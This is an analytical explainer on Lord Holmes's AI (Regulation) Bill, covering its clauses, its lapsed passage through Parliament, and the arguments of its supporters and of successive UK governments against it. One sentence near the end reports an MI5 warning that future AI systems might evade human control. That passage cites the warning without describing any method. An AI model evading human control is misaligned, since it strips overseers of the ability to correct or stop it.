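# Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill and the UK government's case against it

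## What the bill says and what happened to it in Parliament

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative life peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords in November 2023 and again in March 2025. The bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate the UK's existing regulators, and it would put principles for AI regulation into statute. The Lords passed the first version in May 2024, but a general election ended it before the House of Commons took it up. The second version lapsed in April 2026 without a debate.

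Both were private member's bills, draft laws proposed by an individual member rather than the government. In the Lords, a ballot at the start of each session sets the order of the first 25, and members may introduce others behind those at any time, according to UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills ballot 2024* (2024). Few become law because a Lords bill without government backing has to get through second reading in the Commons without debate, and one MP's objection is enough to stop it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26*, a page on a site that republishes parliamentary records.

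Holmes drafted his bill against a policy that the then Conservative government had set out in a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, in March 2023. Under this policy, known as the sectoral approach, there would be no AI statute or AI regulator. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. A government team with no statutory basis, called the central function, would help the regulators coordinate. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces an exchange from December 2023 in which Viscount Camrose, then a minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defended the arrangement as "an adaptive model".

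The government had also just founded the AI Safety Institute, announcing it at the Bletchley Park summit a few weeks before Holmes introduced his bill, as JD Supra notes. The institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, Holmes (2026) called this change "not helpful" to public trust. According to the government in Westminster Brief, AISI had tested over 30 models by June 2026, and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened safeguards because of its findings. But AISI is a unit of DSIT, and no Act of Parliament protects it. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer who wants to give it a statutory basis, warned in a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026) that a future government could shut it down overnight. The following month, a peer pointed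 out in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AISI also cannot make companies cooperate, and the minister who replied did not dispute this.

### The nine clauses

The 2023 text, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, is five pages long. Clause 1 requires the Secretary of State to create the AI Authority by regulations, the detailed rules that a minister makes under powers in an Act. It also gives the Authority eleven functions. The Authority would ensure that regulators take account of AI and align their approaches to it. It would look for gaps in their responsibilities and coordinate a review of whether existing legislation, on matters such as product safety and privacy, is adequate for AI. It would also monitor how well the whole framework works, assess AI risks across the economy, and look for new trends in consultation with industry. Finally,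 it would support test schemes for new products, accredit independent AI auditors, educate businesses and the public, and promote compatibility with other countries' rules.

Holmes told the Lords that he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator", and that in many ways the regulator's scope would not be much bigger than that of the unit DSIT was planning. The bill's text supports this, as it contains no power to license AI models or test them before release and does not mention the AI Safety Institute. It uses the word "ensure" to describe the Authority's role but gives it no express power to direct another regulator and no other stated means of ensuring anything, though the regulations that set it up might supply some. The coordinating role was still unfilled in September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* found that many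 regulators deal with some AI harms and no single body coordinates them.

Clause 2 sets out fourteen principles. The first five are the White Paper's, almost word for word. The next three concern businesses, which should be transparent about their AI, test it thoroughly and transparently, and comply with the law on data protection, privacy and intellectual property. Another five concern AI systems, which should comply with equalities legislation, be inclusive by design, avoid unlawful discrimination (including, where practicable, discrimination carried over from input data), meet the needs of poorer, older and disabled people, and generate data that others can find and reuse. The last principle is that any burden on a person or activity should be proportionate to its benefits, given the risk, the cost and the effect on the UK's international competitiveness.

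Clause 3 would require the Authority to work with regulators to build regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products on real customers at small scale under supervision. Holmes took the idea from a 2016 scheme for financial technology, which he says well over 50 jurisdictions have copied. A firm testing a regulated activity would still need authorisation or registration before the test began.

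Under clause 4, the Secretary of State would have to make regulations requiring any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have a designated AI officer, whom Holmes calls the "AI responsible officer" in his speeches. The officer would have to ensure that the business uses AI safely, ethically and without bias and, so far as reasonably practicable, that the data it feeds into AI is unbiased. The clause has no exemption for small firms, but Holmes said the officer is a role and need not take up "a whole person in a start-up" (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024).

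The same clause would amend section 414C(7)(b) of the Companies Act 2006, which lists matters that quoted companies (broadly, those with shares on a major stock exchange) cover in their annual strategic report, such as the environment and employees. Holmes would add the company's development, deployment or use of AI, and the name and activities of its AI officer.

Clause 5 is the one that the creative industries care about most. It tells the Secretary of State to make regulations with four elements:

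- Anyone involved in training AI would give the Authority a record of all third-party data and intellectual property used in the training.
- They would also assure the Authority that they use this material by informed consent and in line with copyright.
- Anyone supplying a product or service involving AI would give customers clear labelling and "health warnings", and a chance to give or withhold consent in advance.
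- Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would let auditors accredited by the Authority examine its systems.

A later line in the clause lets ministers decide, through regulations, whether a developer must get express consent before using a work or may treat consent as implied unless the owner objects. The two rules would produce very different markets for training data, and the value of the consent requirement to a novelist or a record label depends on which one ministers choose.

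Clause 6 requires the Authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement, and Holmes called it probably the most important clause in the bill. Clause 7 defines AI as technology that enables someone to program or train a device or software, in pursuit of a specific objective, to perceive environments through data, interpret data by automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. The definition expressly includes generative AI. Holmes said he had drawn it "deliberately broadly" and that the House should debate it. Clause 8 sets out how ministers make the regulations and allows those regulations to create offences and impose fines. Clause 9 extends the bill to the whole UK and brings it into force on the day it passes.

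### What would bind whom

Almost nothing in the bill would bind anyone on that day. The fourteen principles apply only to the AI Authority, which would not exist until the Secretary of State made regulations creating it, and clause 1 sets no deadline for those regulations. Even then, the Authority would only have to "have regard" to the principles, which means it must take them into account but may decide not to follow them.

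Clause 2 states that any business using AI "should" be transparent about it, but this gives no business a duty. A bank that refused to explain how its software had turned down a loan would not breach the clause, and the customer would gain no new right to challenge the decision. The text also gives existing regulators no duty to apply the principles, so the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks, could ignore them without breaching the clause. Holmes's February 2026 summary accurately describes the bill as placing the principles "on a statutory footing", but that phrase could easily lead a reader to expect rights and duties that the clause does not create.

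Clauses 4 and 5 would impose duties on businesses only once a minister had made regulations. The amendment to the Companies Act would change the law directly, so quoted companies would have to report on their use of AI from the day it took effect, though they would have no AI officer to name until regulations were made under clause 4.

Those regulations could apply very widely. Clause 4 covers any business that "uses" AI, and clause 7 defines AI broadly, so on a literal reading a café that takes bookings through a chatbot would need an AI officer. Holmes told the Lords that the proportionality principle would keep this in check. But under the bill that principle binds the Authority, while the Secretary of State writes the regulations and must consult the Authority first but need not follow its advice. A sensible minister would presumably exempt the café or ask very little of it, but the bill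 does not require this.

The enforcement power is just as open-ended. Regulations under the bill "may create offences and require payment of fees, penalties and fines", but the bill does not specify any offences or cap the fines. Both Houses would have to approve any regulations that create offences or penalties, or that concern the Authority or the principles. Other regulations, such as an AI-officer rule with no penalty attached, would stand unless one House voted to annul them. Holmes said that regulations affecting Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland would have to go through the devolved legislatures, but clause 8 only requires ministers to lay the regulations before them, not to obtain their consent.

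Ministers could also rewrite much of the Act after it passed. After consulting whomever they thought appropriate, they could use regulations to change the Authority's functions, the principles, the description of a sandbox and the duties of AI officers, or to dissolve the Authority. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks every bill for excessive ministerial powers, objected to this within a month. Its *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023) called the text "a framework bill", noted that it does not define "relevant regulators", and drew the House's attention to the "wide powers to rewrite significant parts of the Bill".

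The committee acknowledged that private members draft without the government's lawyers, and other parts of the bill show signs of this. In clause 5, for instance, the labelling and audit rules do not follow grammatically from the words that introduce them, "any person involved in training AI must". A government department could easily fix that. The dissolution power is a more substantive problem, because a government hostile to the Authority could abolish it with one vote in each House and no new Act. The Authority would therefore be only somewhat safer than AISI is now.

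### Two attempts in the Lords

Holmes's first bill came in through the ballot, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, and moved quickly. It had its first reading, a formality without debate, on 22 November 2023. Second reading, the debate on a bill's general merits, followed on 22 March 2024, and the opening speeches were largely favourable. One of Holmes's Conservative colleagues had searched the White Paper for a list of the country's regulators without finding one. He hoped the gap analysis in clause 1 would survive even if the rest of the bill did not.

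On 24 April the House discharged the order of commitment, so the bill skipped its committee stage. The Lords do this when nobody has put down amendments. Peers go through a bill line by line in committee, and without that stage the definition of AI that Holmes had invited them to debate went through as he had drafted it. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023) still gives the text of 22 November 2023 as the current version.

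The Lords gave the bill its third reading on 10 May 2024. They added a privilege amendment, standard wording which acknowledges that the Commons controls taxation and spending, then passed the bill and sent it to the Commons. Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* records Labour's spokesman, Lord Leong, welcoming "the principles behind the Bill" and Camrose confirming that the government did not support it. Passage through the Lords is limited evidence of the bill's prospects, because governments commonly let private members' bills through that House, knowing that they can stop them in the Commons.

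The bill fell before the Commons could decide on it. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called a general election on 22 May, twelve days after third reading, and unfinished bills lapse when a Parliament ends. Clyde & Co's *The relaunched UK AI Regulation Bill* (2025) described the bill as back at "square one".

Holmes reintroduced the bill, unchanged in substance, on 4 March 2025, under the new Labour government. Whittaker's note for the law firm Burges Salmon, *AI Regulations for the UK?*, described it as the same bill that Holmes had brought in 2023, and the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority* lists the same tasks for the Authority. This time the bill ranked behind those drawn in the session's ballot, which had taken place in July 2024.

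This second bill did not get past first reading, the last stage listed in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025). In November 2025, Holmes asked ministers when they would publish a consultation and a bill of their own, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate* (2025).

The session ended on 29 April 2026. As IBTimes UK explained that day, a bill lapses at prorogation, the formal close of a session, unless it has permission to carry over into the next. Holmes's bill had no such permission, so it lapsed after almost fourteen months at first reading, without Parliament having debated or rejected it.

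Holmes therefore had no bill before the House when he opened a short debate on 4 June 2026. He asked what assessment the government had made of the case for a cross-sector AI bill, a single statute covering AI in every field of the economy. Such debates last about an hour and end with a minister's reply and no vote. Holmes had eight minutes to speak, and most other speakers had around two. He again called for principles in statute, AI responsible officers, labelling and public engagement, but did not mention the AI Authority in his opening speech.

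Lord Harper, a Conservative and former minister, opposed a single AI regulator but said he would support a short Act giving existing regulators a duty to adopt the principles. Such an Act would be smaller than Holmes's bill, but its duty would apply to more bodies, because clause 2 of the bill places the duty only on the Authority. The minister answered that the regulators who know each sector should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

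Holmes had not reintroduced the bill by mid-November 2026. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Bills* lists 206 bills for the 2026–27 session, and his is not among them. The list includes the Artificial Intelligence (Consent and Misuse) Bill and the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which both began in the Commons and were still waiting for a second reading.

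## The case for an AI Authority and principles in law

When Holmes opened the second-reading debate in March 2024, he gave three reasons to legislate: social, democratic and economic. The social reason was the good that AI could do in schools and hospitals. He mentioned a breast-screening trial in NHS Grampian that had reported promising results the day before (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024)). He thought the public would need to trust AI before the country could benefit, so he stressed public engagement.

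Lord Holmes gave a democratic reason for the bill, warning that deepfakes could destroy trust in a year when 40% of the world's democracies were holding elections. His legal argument was that the UK could follow the EU's 892-page Act with a shorter one and let judges develop it through precedent. This argument fits his bill rather badly, because judges develop the law when people bring claims, and clause 2 gives nobody a new claim, except perhaps against the Authority for ignoring its principles.

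Holmes's economic argument began with a forecast by the accountancy firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. The forecast doesn't show whether a statute would win the UK a bigger share of that gain, so the argument depends on his next claim, that "regulated markets perform better".

Lord Holmes wants what he calls "right-size" regulation, with a few principles judged by outcomes instead of detailed rules. He accepts that heavy-handed regulation would stifle innovation, but he doesn't think the only alternative is to give developers a free hand. He cites the 2016 sandbox for financial technology as an example, and in June 2026 he also cited the telecoms regulation of earlier decades, which he said had enabled the industry to grow. Viscount Chandos, who backed the bill, said a representative of the drug company Merck had told a Lords committee that life sciences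 thrive in countries with strong regulation.

These examples show that an industry can grow under regulation, but not that this bill is proportionate. Baroness Moyo supported the bill but worried, according to Hansard, that the Authority would come to treat innovation as a secondary objective. The bill's text gives some grounds for this concern, since it mentions support for innovation mainly as something for the Authority to evaluate.

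Holmes argued at third reading in May 2024 that businesses want certainty and would align themselves with the EU's AI Act if the UK did not provide it. This argument seems most persuasive for firms that sell only in the UK, because those that sell AI systems in the EU have to follow the EU's rules whatever Parliament does.

He was also impatient with the idea of waiting, and asked what anyone would know in twelve months that they did not know already. The question is hard to answer for automated decisions about jobs and loans, which companies were already making. It has less force for the most advanced models, whose abilities have changed a great deal since he asked it.

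### A coordinator and a set of familiar principles

Holmes described the Authority as "horizontally focused", meaning that it would look for gaps across every regulator's field. His usual example is a job applicant whom an AI system has rejected. No regulator covers recruitment, whereas a customer with a complaint about a bank can go to a financial regulator.

Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative, found a different problem in education, where the Department for Education, the schools inspectorate Ofsted, the exams regulator Ofqual and the Office for Students share responsibility. Holmes (2024), in an account of the debate on his website, quotes Young asking who was looking at the use of AI to mark homework or exam papers. The Authority could provide the coordination these bodies need, but in recruitment somebody needs to be given responsibility in the first place, which the Authority could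 only recommend.

Holmes based his case for putting the principles in law on the government's own White Paper. He told the Lords that if the principles were "good enough to be in the White Paper", ministers should commit to them in statute. The argument is effective in debate because a minister must then explain why regulators should follow the principles but have no legal duty to do so.

The case is weaker as an argument about law. A word like "fairness" can work well in guidance, where each regulator adapts it to its own field, but it can cause trouble in a statute, where a court may have to decide what it means. Holmes's bill mostly avoids this problem by addressing the principles only to the Authority, which must have regard to them. That makes it easy for a government to move the principles from the White Paper into statute, but it also means that doing so would change little.

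### "All eyes, no hands"

Holmes took his best-known criticism of the government from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies how data and AI affect society. In February 2024 ministers published their response to the White Paper consultation. Within a day, Michael Birtwistle, the institute's associate director for law and policy, issued a statement calling their approach "all eyes, no hands". He credited ministers with building expertise, including the AI Safety Institute, but argued that they had equipped themselves to see risks coming without taking the powers or money to prevent them, or even to react well afterwards.

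The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) supported this case by pointing out that the government had offered regulators £10 million, while the UK spends hundreds of millions of pounds a year on safety in other critical industries. It also said that the government's approach relied on the goodwill of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta, and that no regulator would be responsible for the effects of AI in the workplace, or in tax and benefits administration, where the government was developing its own AI services. Birtwistle wanted binding legislation soon, because he expected a law to take a year or more to pass.

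Six weeks later Holmes used the phrase in his closing speech, saying ministers had given themselves "all the eyes and not the hands to act".

The criticism also applies, in part, to his own bill. Five of the Authority's eleven functions consist of reviewing, monitoring or horizon-scanning, so clause 1 would mostly give the government more capacity to observe. The powers to act are in clauses 4, 5 and 8, under which ministers would write duties for businesses and could attach fines to them. The bill also leaves the complaint about resources unanswered because it sets no budget for the Authority, though a private member could hardly have set one, since only ministers can ask Parliament for public money.

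### Eight people affected by AI

By 2025 Holmes was arguing less from forecasts and more from individual cases. *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (Holmes, 2025) describes eight archetypes based on real situations: a voter, a scam victim, a benefit claimant, a job seeker, a teenager, a photographer, a transplant patient and a headteacher. Each case ends with the clauses he believes would help.

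The job seeker is a recent graduate who keeps applying for suitable jobs and never gets an interview. She suspects that automated shortlisting is discriminating against her, but does not know how to challenge it. Holmes points out that no law deals specifically with AI in employment, so she would have to bring a claim under the Equality Act 2010. He cites findings by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, that recruitment tools collected too much personal data, lacked transparency and could be biased. He also cites the tool that Amazon dropped in 2018 because it marked down CVs that mentioned "women's" activities.

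Holmes says clauses 1, 2 and 4 would help the rejected job applicant. Clause 4 looks the most useful, because once ministers had made the regulations, the employer would need an AI officer with a duty to ensure its systems did not discriminate. Under clause 1, the Authority would presumably report that nobody regulates recruitment, and someone else would then have to act on the report. But none of the three clauses would require anyone to tell her that AI had rejected her, which Holmes stresses most in his speeches. The labelling rule in clause 5 would not help either, because it is for customers, and a job applicant is not the employer's customer.

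In another case, the Department for Work and Pensions has suspended a claimant's universal credit, possibly because of an algorithm's mistake, and the claimant cannot find out why or where to appeal. Holmes cites an investigation by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which found that an algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud and error. He adds that the department had tested its systems for unfair outcomes only on age, gender and pregnancy.

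Here Holmes names only clause 2, which would do very little for the claimant. It places no duty on the DWP, and the AI officers and audits in clauses 4 and 5 are for businesses. A government department is not a business in any ordinary sense. Holmes seems to recognise this, since he also points to a separate private member's bill on automated decisions by public authorities, from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. That bill addresses the claimant's problem much more directly.

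In the voter's case, Holmes revises something he had said a year earlier. He now cites research that found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled misinformation in the UK's 2024 election and concluded that AI had not meaningfully affected the result. The remaining harm was the damage to trust. He quotes a survey by the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the pollster Ipsos in which 58% of people were concerned about the impact of deepfakes. For the photographer's case, he uses a survey of members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for writers. Only 7% had given permission for the use of their work, and 92% wanted compensation for past use.

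### The 2026 brief and the polls

Holmes condensed the case into a two-page brief in February 2026. He summed up what was missing as "3C's": clarity, consistency and coherence. Ministers had indicated that they might need targeted laws on frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and a testing scheme called the AI Growth Lab. Holmes argued that if existing law had gaps in all of those areas, it made little sense to keep dealing with them one at a time. He also complained that ministers had not defined "UK AI sovereignty", though his bill doesn't address that either.

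Lord Holmes kept to the same themes in the debate of 4 June 2026, saying he could make the case for a cross-sector bill in one word: yes. After the minister replied, he asked her what happens in a domain with no competent regulator, and how citizens could expect consistent treatment across health, education, tax and benefits without "a guiding mind" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The brief also cites 89% public support for an independent regulator, a figure that other supporters have taken up. It comes from a nationally representative poll of 1,928 UK adults that the Ada Lovelace Institute ran in late 2025. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* describes the result much as Holmes does, as support for a regulator with enforcement powers. But *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), by an associate director at the institute, describes it differently, reporting that 89%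 said it was important that AI "is regulated independently" and 1% said it was not at all important.

The Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office are already independent regulators, so a person could give that answer and be content with the sectoral approach. The poll is strong evidence that the public does not want companies to regulate themselves, but much weaker evidence for a new AI Authority, particularly one that a minister could dissolve by regulations.

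On other questions the public seems to want more than Holmes proposes. According to Parker, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. The bill requires neither. Only 38% agreed that keeping up with other countries was important even if it meant lighter rules. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so the exact percentages should be treated with caution, but that tendency doesn't easily explain the low agreement with the statement about lighter rules.

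An earlier survey also fits Holmes's view that regulation helps adoption. In November 2024, the research organisation NatCen surveyed members of its randomly recruited panel for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, as NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* reports that 72% of 3,513 UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022–23. However, people who say they would feel more comfortable with AI would not necessarily use it more.

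### What his supporters wanted

The peers who spoke for the bill in March 2024 wanted different things from it. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher and former Lord Chief Justice, wanted consistency and simplicity. He said that 19th-century courts had sometimes made the mistake of creating separate rules for separate markets, and he feared Parliament would repeat it with AI. He also thought regulation had become too complex to work, and he liked the bill because it was short and based on principles.

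Thomas did not want a large statutory regulator and had no objection to self-regulation, provided that the regulator was independent and had the support of the courts and Parliament. By June 2026 he had moved some way from this, and called for a unified set of principles, adjusted for each sector where necessary and "preferably with a single regulator". He gave the example of the legal profession, where AI raises questions of confidentiality, bias and copyright that also come up everywhere else.

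Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who campaigns on children's safety online, accepted that regulating AI sector by sector might be better. But she said it would take an enormous number of new laws, and that the digital bills then before Parliament did not address AI. She wanted clause 2 to cover children's rights and development, employment rights and the public interest, and to make clear that illegal material is illegal whether or not AI created it. She cited the Stanford Internet Observatory, which had found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset used to train image generators. Kidron also supported having AI responsible officers. The head of a privacy professionals' association had told her that the world would need hundreds of thousands of AI professionals, with standards to work to, and that the UK was well placed to train them.

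Lord Freyberg spoke for visual artists. He described a leaked list of more than 16,000 artists whose work had allegedly been used without their consent to train the image generator Midjourney. He welcomed the bill's rules on consent and record-keeping but said that artists would have liked a clause on payment, a request that DACS's *AI [Regulation] Bill debated in House of Lords* also reports. DACS is a copyright society for artists, and Freyberg is a member.

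Holmes had told the House that creators wanted a "consented, negotiated, paid-for" arrangement and that his bill would deliver change, yet clause 5 never mentions payment. Artists who can refuse consent can ask to be paid for giving it. But if ministers chose the opt-out version of consent, artists who missed the chance to object would have nothing to bargain with.

In a speech reproduced in Church in Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2024), the Bishop of Worcester supported the bill's aims, citing human dignity and the duty to protect people who cannot always help themselves. He praised the White Paper's principles but said they needed to be backed by legal powers and by financial penalties for companies that intentionally flouted good practice. He also objected to taxpayers paying to find gaps in regulation and run sandboxes for some of the richest companies in history,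 and preferred the industry-funded model of the Online Safety Act. A minister could move towards that model by introducing fees through regulations under clause 8, but the bill does not require it.

Clement-Jones called the bill "a really good start", and in his speech in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) he set out what he thought would have to follow. He wanted cross-sector rules that varied with the level of risk and applied to both developers and users of AI, with additional rules for sectors such as finance. He also wanted common standards for risk assessment, audit and monitoring to support those rules, a route to redress for people, and explicit legislation on the public sector's use of intrusive technologies such as live facial recognition. Holmes's bill provides for audits but does not sort AI systems by risk or create a right to redress,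 so Clement-Jones was in effect backing it as the first stage of a larger law.

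## Why Conservative and Labour governments declined the bill

Viscount Camrose replied for the Conservative government at the end of the second-reading debate in March 2024. He said ministers recognised what the bill was trying to do but had "reservations" about it. Most of his objections to its main proposals were about timing. He never said that an AI Authority or an AI law would be wrong in principle, and he expected some legislation to be necessary eventually. Labour ministers have since put more weight on the argument that the regulators who know each sector should deal with most AI systems.

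### Camrose's objections and Holmes's answers

Camrose argued that existing regulators could act on AI at once, while ministers would have to design a new system. The government had asked the key regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. Holmes answered with a Yorkshire saying, "see all, hear all, do nowt" (Hansard). The regulators published their plans, and at third reading in May Camrose could point to a government web page that collected them, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) records. The plans set out what each regulator was doing about AI, so the charge of doing nothing was a little harsh. But they did not help with Holmes's usual example, recruitment, which has no regulator to publish a plan.

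On the AI Authority, Camrose said that a non-statutory central function was the most proportionate way to coordinate regulators "at present". A team in his department was already monitoring AI risks and would soon consult on a register of risks across the economy, with a steering committee to follow. Once the team's role was clearer, ministers could decide whether it should stay inside government. Holmes had compared his Authority to this unit, so he and Camrose mostly disagreed about whether it needed a basis in law. Lord Thomas thought it did, because a small body within a ministry was the wrong place for work that "has to be done openly".

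Camrose also warned that laws passed too soon could fail to reduce the risks, impose disproportionate burdens or quickly go out of date. In May he added that it was better to wait and legislate for specific risks than to pass "blanket legislation" for all of them. Holmes answered that regulation based on principles "can move as the technology moves". Holmes is more convincing about his own bill, because it contains very little technical detail that could go out of date. But much of its flexibility comes from letting ministers rewrite the Act by regulations, which the Lords committee on delegated powers had complained about. A bill that left less to ministers would have given Parliament more control, but Camrose could more easily have argued that it would go out of date.

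Camrose thought it too early to require AI responsible officers, even at companies building the most capable systems. He said that for most uses of AI, the requirement could quickly become a burden out of proportion to the risk. Holmes replied that the role need not be full-time. Camrose's objection to clause 4 as drafted is strong, because the clause covers any business that uses AI. But an exemption for small firms and low-risk uses, which he did not suggest, would address much of it.

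Camrose's last main objection was that labelling technology was at an early stage, and that nobody had yet shown any particular method to be feasible at scale. Holmes had said in his opening speech that AI could itself be part of the solution, but he could have answered more simply that Clause 5 is mainly about telling customers that a product or service involves AI. A bank that assesses loans with AI knows that it does and could say so on the application form. The objection applies much better to deepfakes, because people can strip the label from an image and pass it on.

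The government's position was closest to the bill on regulatory sandboxes. Camrose said the government had funded four regulators to pilot a joint advice service for firms developing AI, due to open in May 2024. The service would offer firms less than the supervised trials in clause 3, but he clearly did not object to the clause's aim.

Although Camrose declined the bill, he said the government anticipated "having to introduce a statutory duty on regulators" to have due regard to the White Paper's principles, after an initial period without one. That duty would have gone further than clause 2 of Holmes's bill, which places its duty only on the Authority. He also said that every country would need to legislate once it better understood the risks from the most capable AI systems, and that the developers of those systems might face binding requirements.

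However, he gave no date for the duty on regulators and no test for when the risks would be understood well enough to legislate. Without either, a government could keep agreeing to legislate one day and never miss a deadline. Holmes saw this and proposed a date in his closing speech: "Let 22 March 2024 be that time." The general election came before the Conservatives had to set their own.

### Peers who did not want a central regulator

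Baroness Stowell, a Conservative who then chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, opposed the bill more directly than Camrose did. She told Holmes she could not support it because she disagreed with the concept of an AI authority. She wanted existing regulators to have powers to hold technology companies to account in their own sectors, along with proper safety tests for the riskiest models. She feared that extensive rules would strengthen the largest companies and hold back British ones.

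Although she was one of the bill's firmest opponents, she supported legislation on copyright. She saw "a clear case for government action now" and wanted ministers to update the law because technology firms were using other people's work without permission or payment. She agreed with Holmes about this problem, which clause 5 of the bill addresses.

Lord Vaizey, a Conservative former minister, said only that he did not "necessarily believe that now is the moment" for an AI safety regulator. He said he favoured regulation and had strongly supported the Online Safety Act, but he thought the Act's text mattered less than the staff and expertise that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had gained to enforce it. He also pointed out that the internet's technical standards had long been self-regulated. He preferred to build on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which Ofcom, the Financial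 Conduct Authority and two other regulators already work together, and complained that there were too many AI bodies with unclear boundaries.

Vaizey's point about staff can be used to argue for or against a new Authority. Expertise is scarce, and the Authority would compete for it with the regulators it was supposed to help. But Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist who supported the bill, thought a regulator with too much on its agenda would do the job feebly, and that AI needed people who worked on nothing else.

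In June 2026 several Conservatives, by then in opposition, still rejected a single regulator. Lord Harper instead proposed a short Act under which existing regulators would balance the principles against their current duties on growth and innovation. He wanted Parliament to move faster than it had on online safety. His position was close to what Camrose had said the government would probably do.

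Lord Markham, speaking from the Conservative front bench, said it was impossible for one regulator to act across business, health, education, defence and the media (Parallel Parliament). This is a good argument against a regulator that replaces the others, but it has much less force against Holmes's bill, in which the Authority would coordinate existing regulators and leave them in charge of their fields. Lord Young of Acton, also a Conservative, argued that red tape would favour big companies with compliance departments over small ones without them, and that the UK should negotiate common rules with the United States. He also cited Anthropic's decision to let AISI evaluate its Mythos model as evidence that companies have a commercial incentive to be safe. One company's cooperation is weak evidence for that, because the companies that matter most here are those that would refuse.

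### Labour's promise and what happened to it

Speaking for Labour at second reading, Baroness Twycross rejected the Conservative government's argument that legislation would be premature. She said that self-regulation was not enough, that Labour would require safety reports from companies developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and that a Labour government "would act decisively and not delay". At third reading Lord Leong, also speaking for Labour, promised that it would "urgently introduce binding regulation" and set up a regulatory innovation office.

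Neither Twycross nor Leong promised to adopt Holmes's bill. Twycross spoke as though an independent AI regulator would eventually be set up, but said Labour remained "open-minded" about the solution. Leong said the purpose, form and extent of regulation would need further debate.

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election limited its pledge on AI regulation to the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech later that month, which set out the new government's programme, kept this limit but said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". A law on those terms would have applied to companies like OpenAI but not to recruiters, banks or benefits offices that use AI. Labour therefore broke no promise by declining Holmes's bill, though it has failed to keep its narrower promise on frontier AI, a subject his bill barely deals with.

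In June 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed their own AI bill by at least a year to prepare a broader one that would also cover copyright. Holmes was still asking for a consultation in November. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that in January 2026 another Conservative, Lord Fairfax, asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", after the head of MI5 had warned that future systems might evade human control. The same month, the government wrote to 19 regulators asking how they would enable safe innovation with AI. Camrose's department had sent a similar request two years earlier.

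The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill. In the short debate Holmes opened on 4 June, two Labour peers questioned their own government. Baroness Alexander asked when it would launch its consultation on AI regulation, and whether it would regulate AI at the point of development as well as the point of use. Lord Watson asked why ministers had dropped the 2024 commitment.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who replied, said that AI is a general-purpose technology, so regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them. She added that some laws, such as the Online Safety Act and data protection law, already applied to AI across sectors. In response to Lord Thomas's point about the legal profession, she said a single AI regulator would risk duplicating the work of existing ones. Her speech gave no date for a consultation. Lord Harper then asked her why the government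 had changed its mind, and she repeated that regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own sectors.

This is a reasonable case against a cross-sector law, but it does not explain why Labour dropped its pledge. The pledge was about the developers of a few very powerful models, and Watson had just argued that the serious risks from those models arise when they are developed. A hospital regulator can check how a hospital uses a chatbot, but neither it nor any other single-sector regulator is in a position to check whether the underlying model can help someone attack a power grid. Lloyd's answer for such models was AISI, which tests them but cannot make companies cooperate.

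She could point to the Regulatory Innovation Office, which Leong had promised and Labour opened in 2024. It pays for regulators to experiment with AI. She could also point to the regulating for growth bill that the government had announced, which would create powers to set up sandboxes across the whole economy. Those powers would give Holmes much of what he wants from clause 3, but the sandboxes would cover new products of every kind and would not be run by an AI Authority.

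Lord Clement-Jones was suspicious of the regulating for growth bill, though he had not yet seen its text. He said the government's briefing notes showed that after a successful trial ministers could permanently disapply the law the trial had suspended. He called this a possible "Henry VIII power grab", meaning that ministers could change Acts of Parliament by regulations. This danger is real, but he had supported Holmes's bill, which would also let ministers rewrite an Act by regulations.

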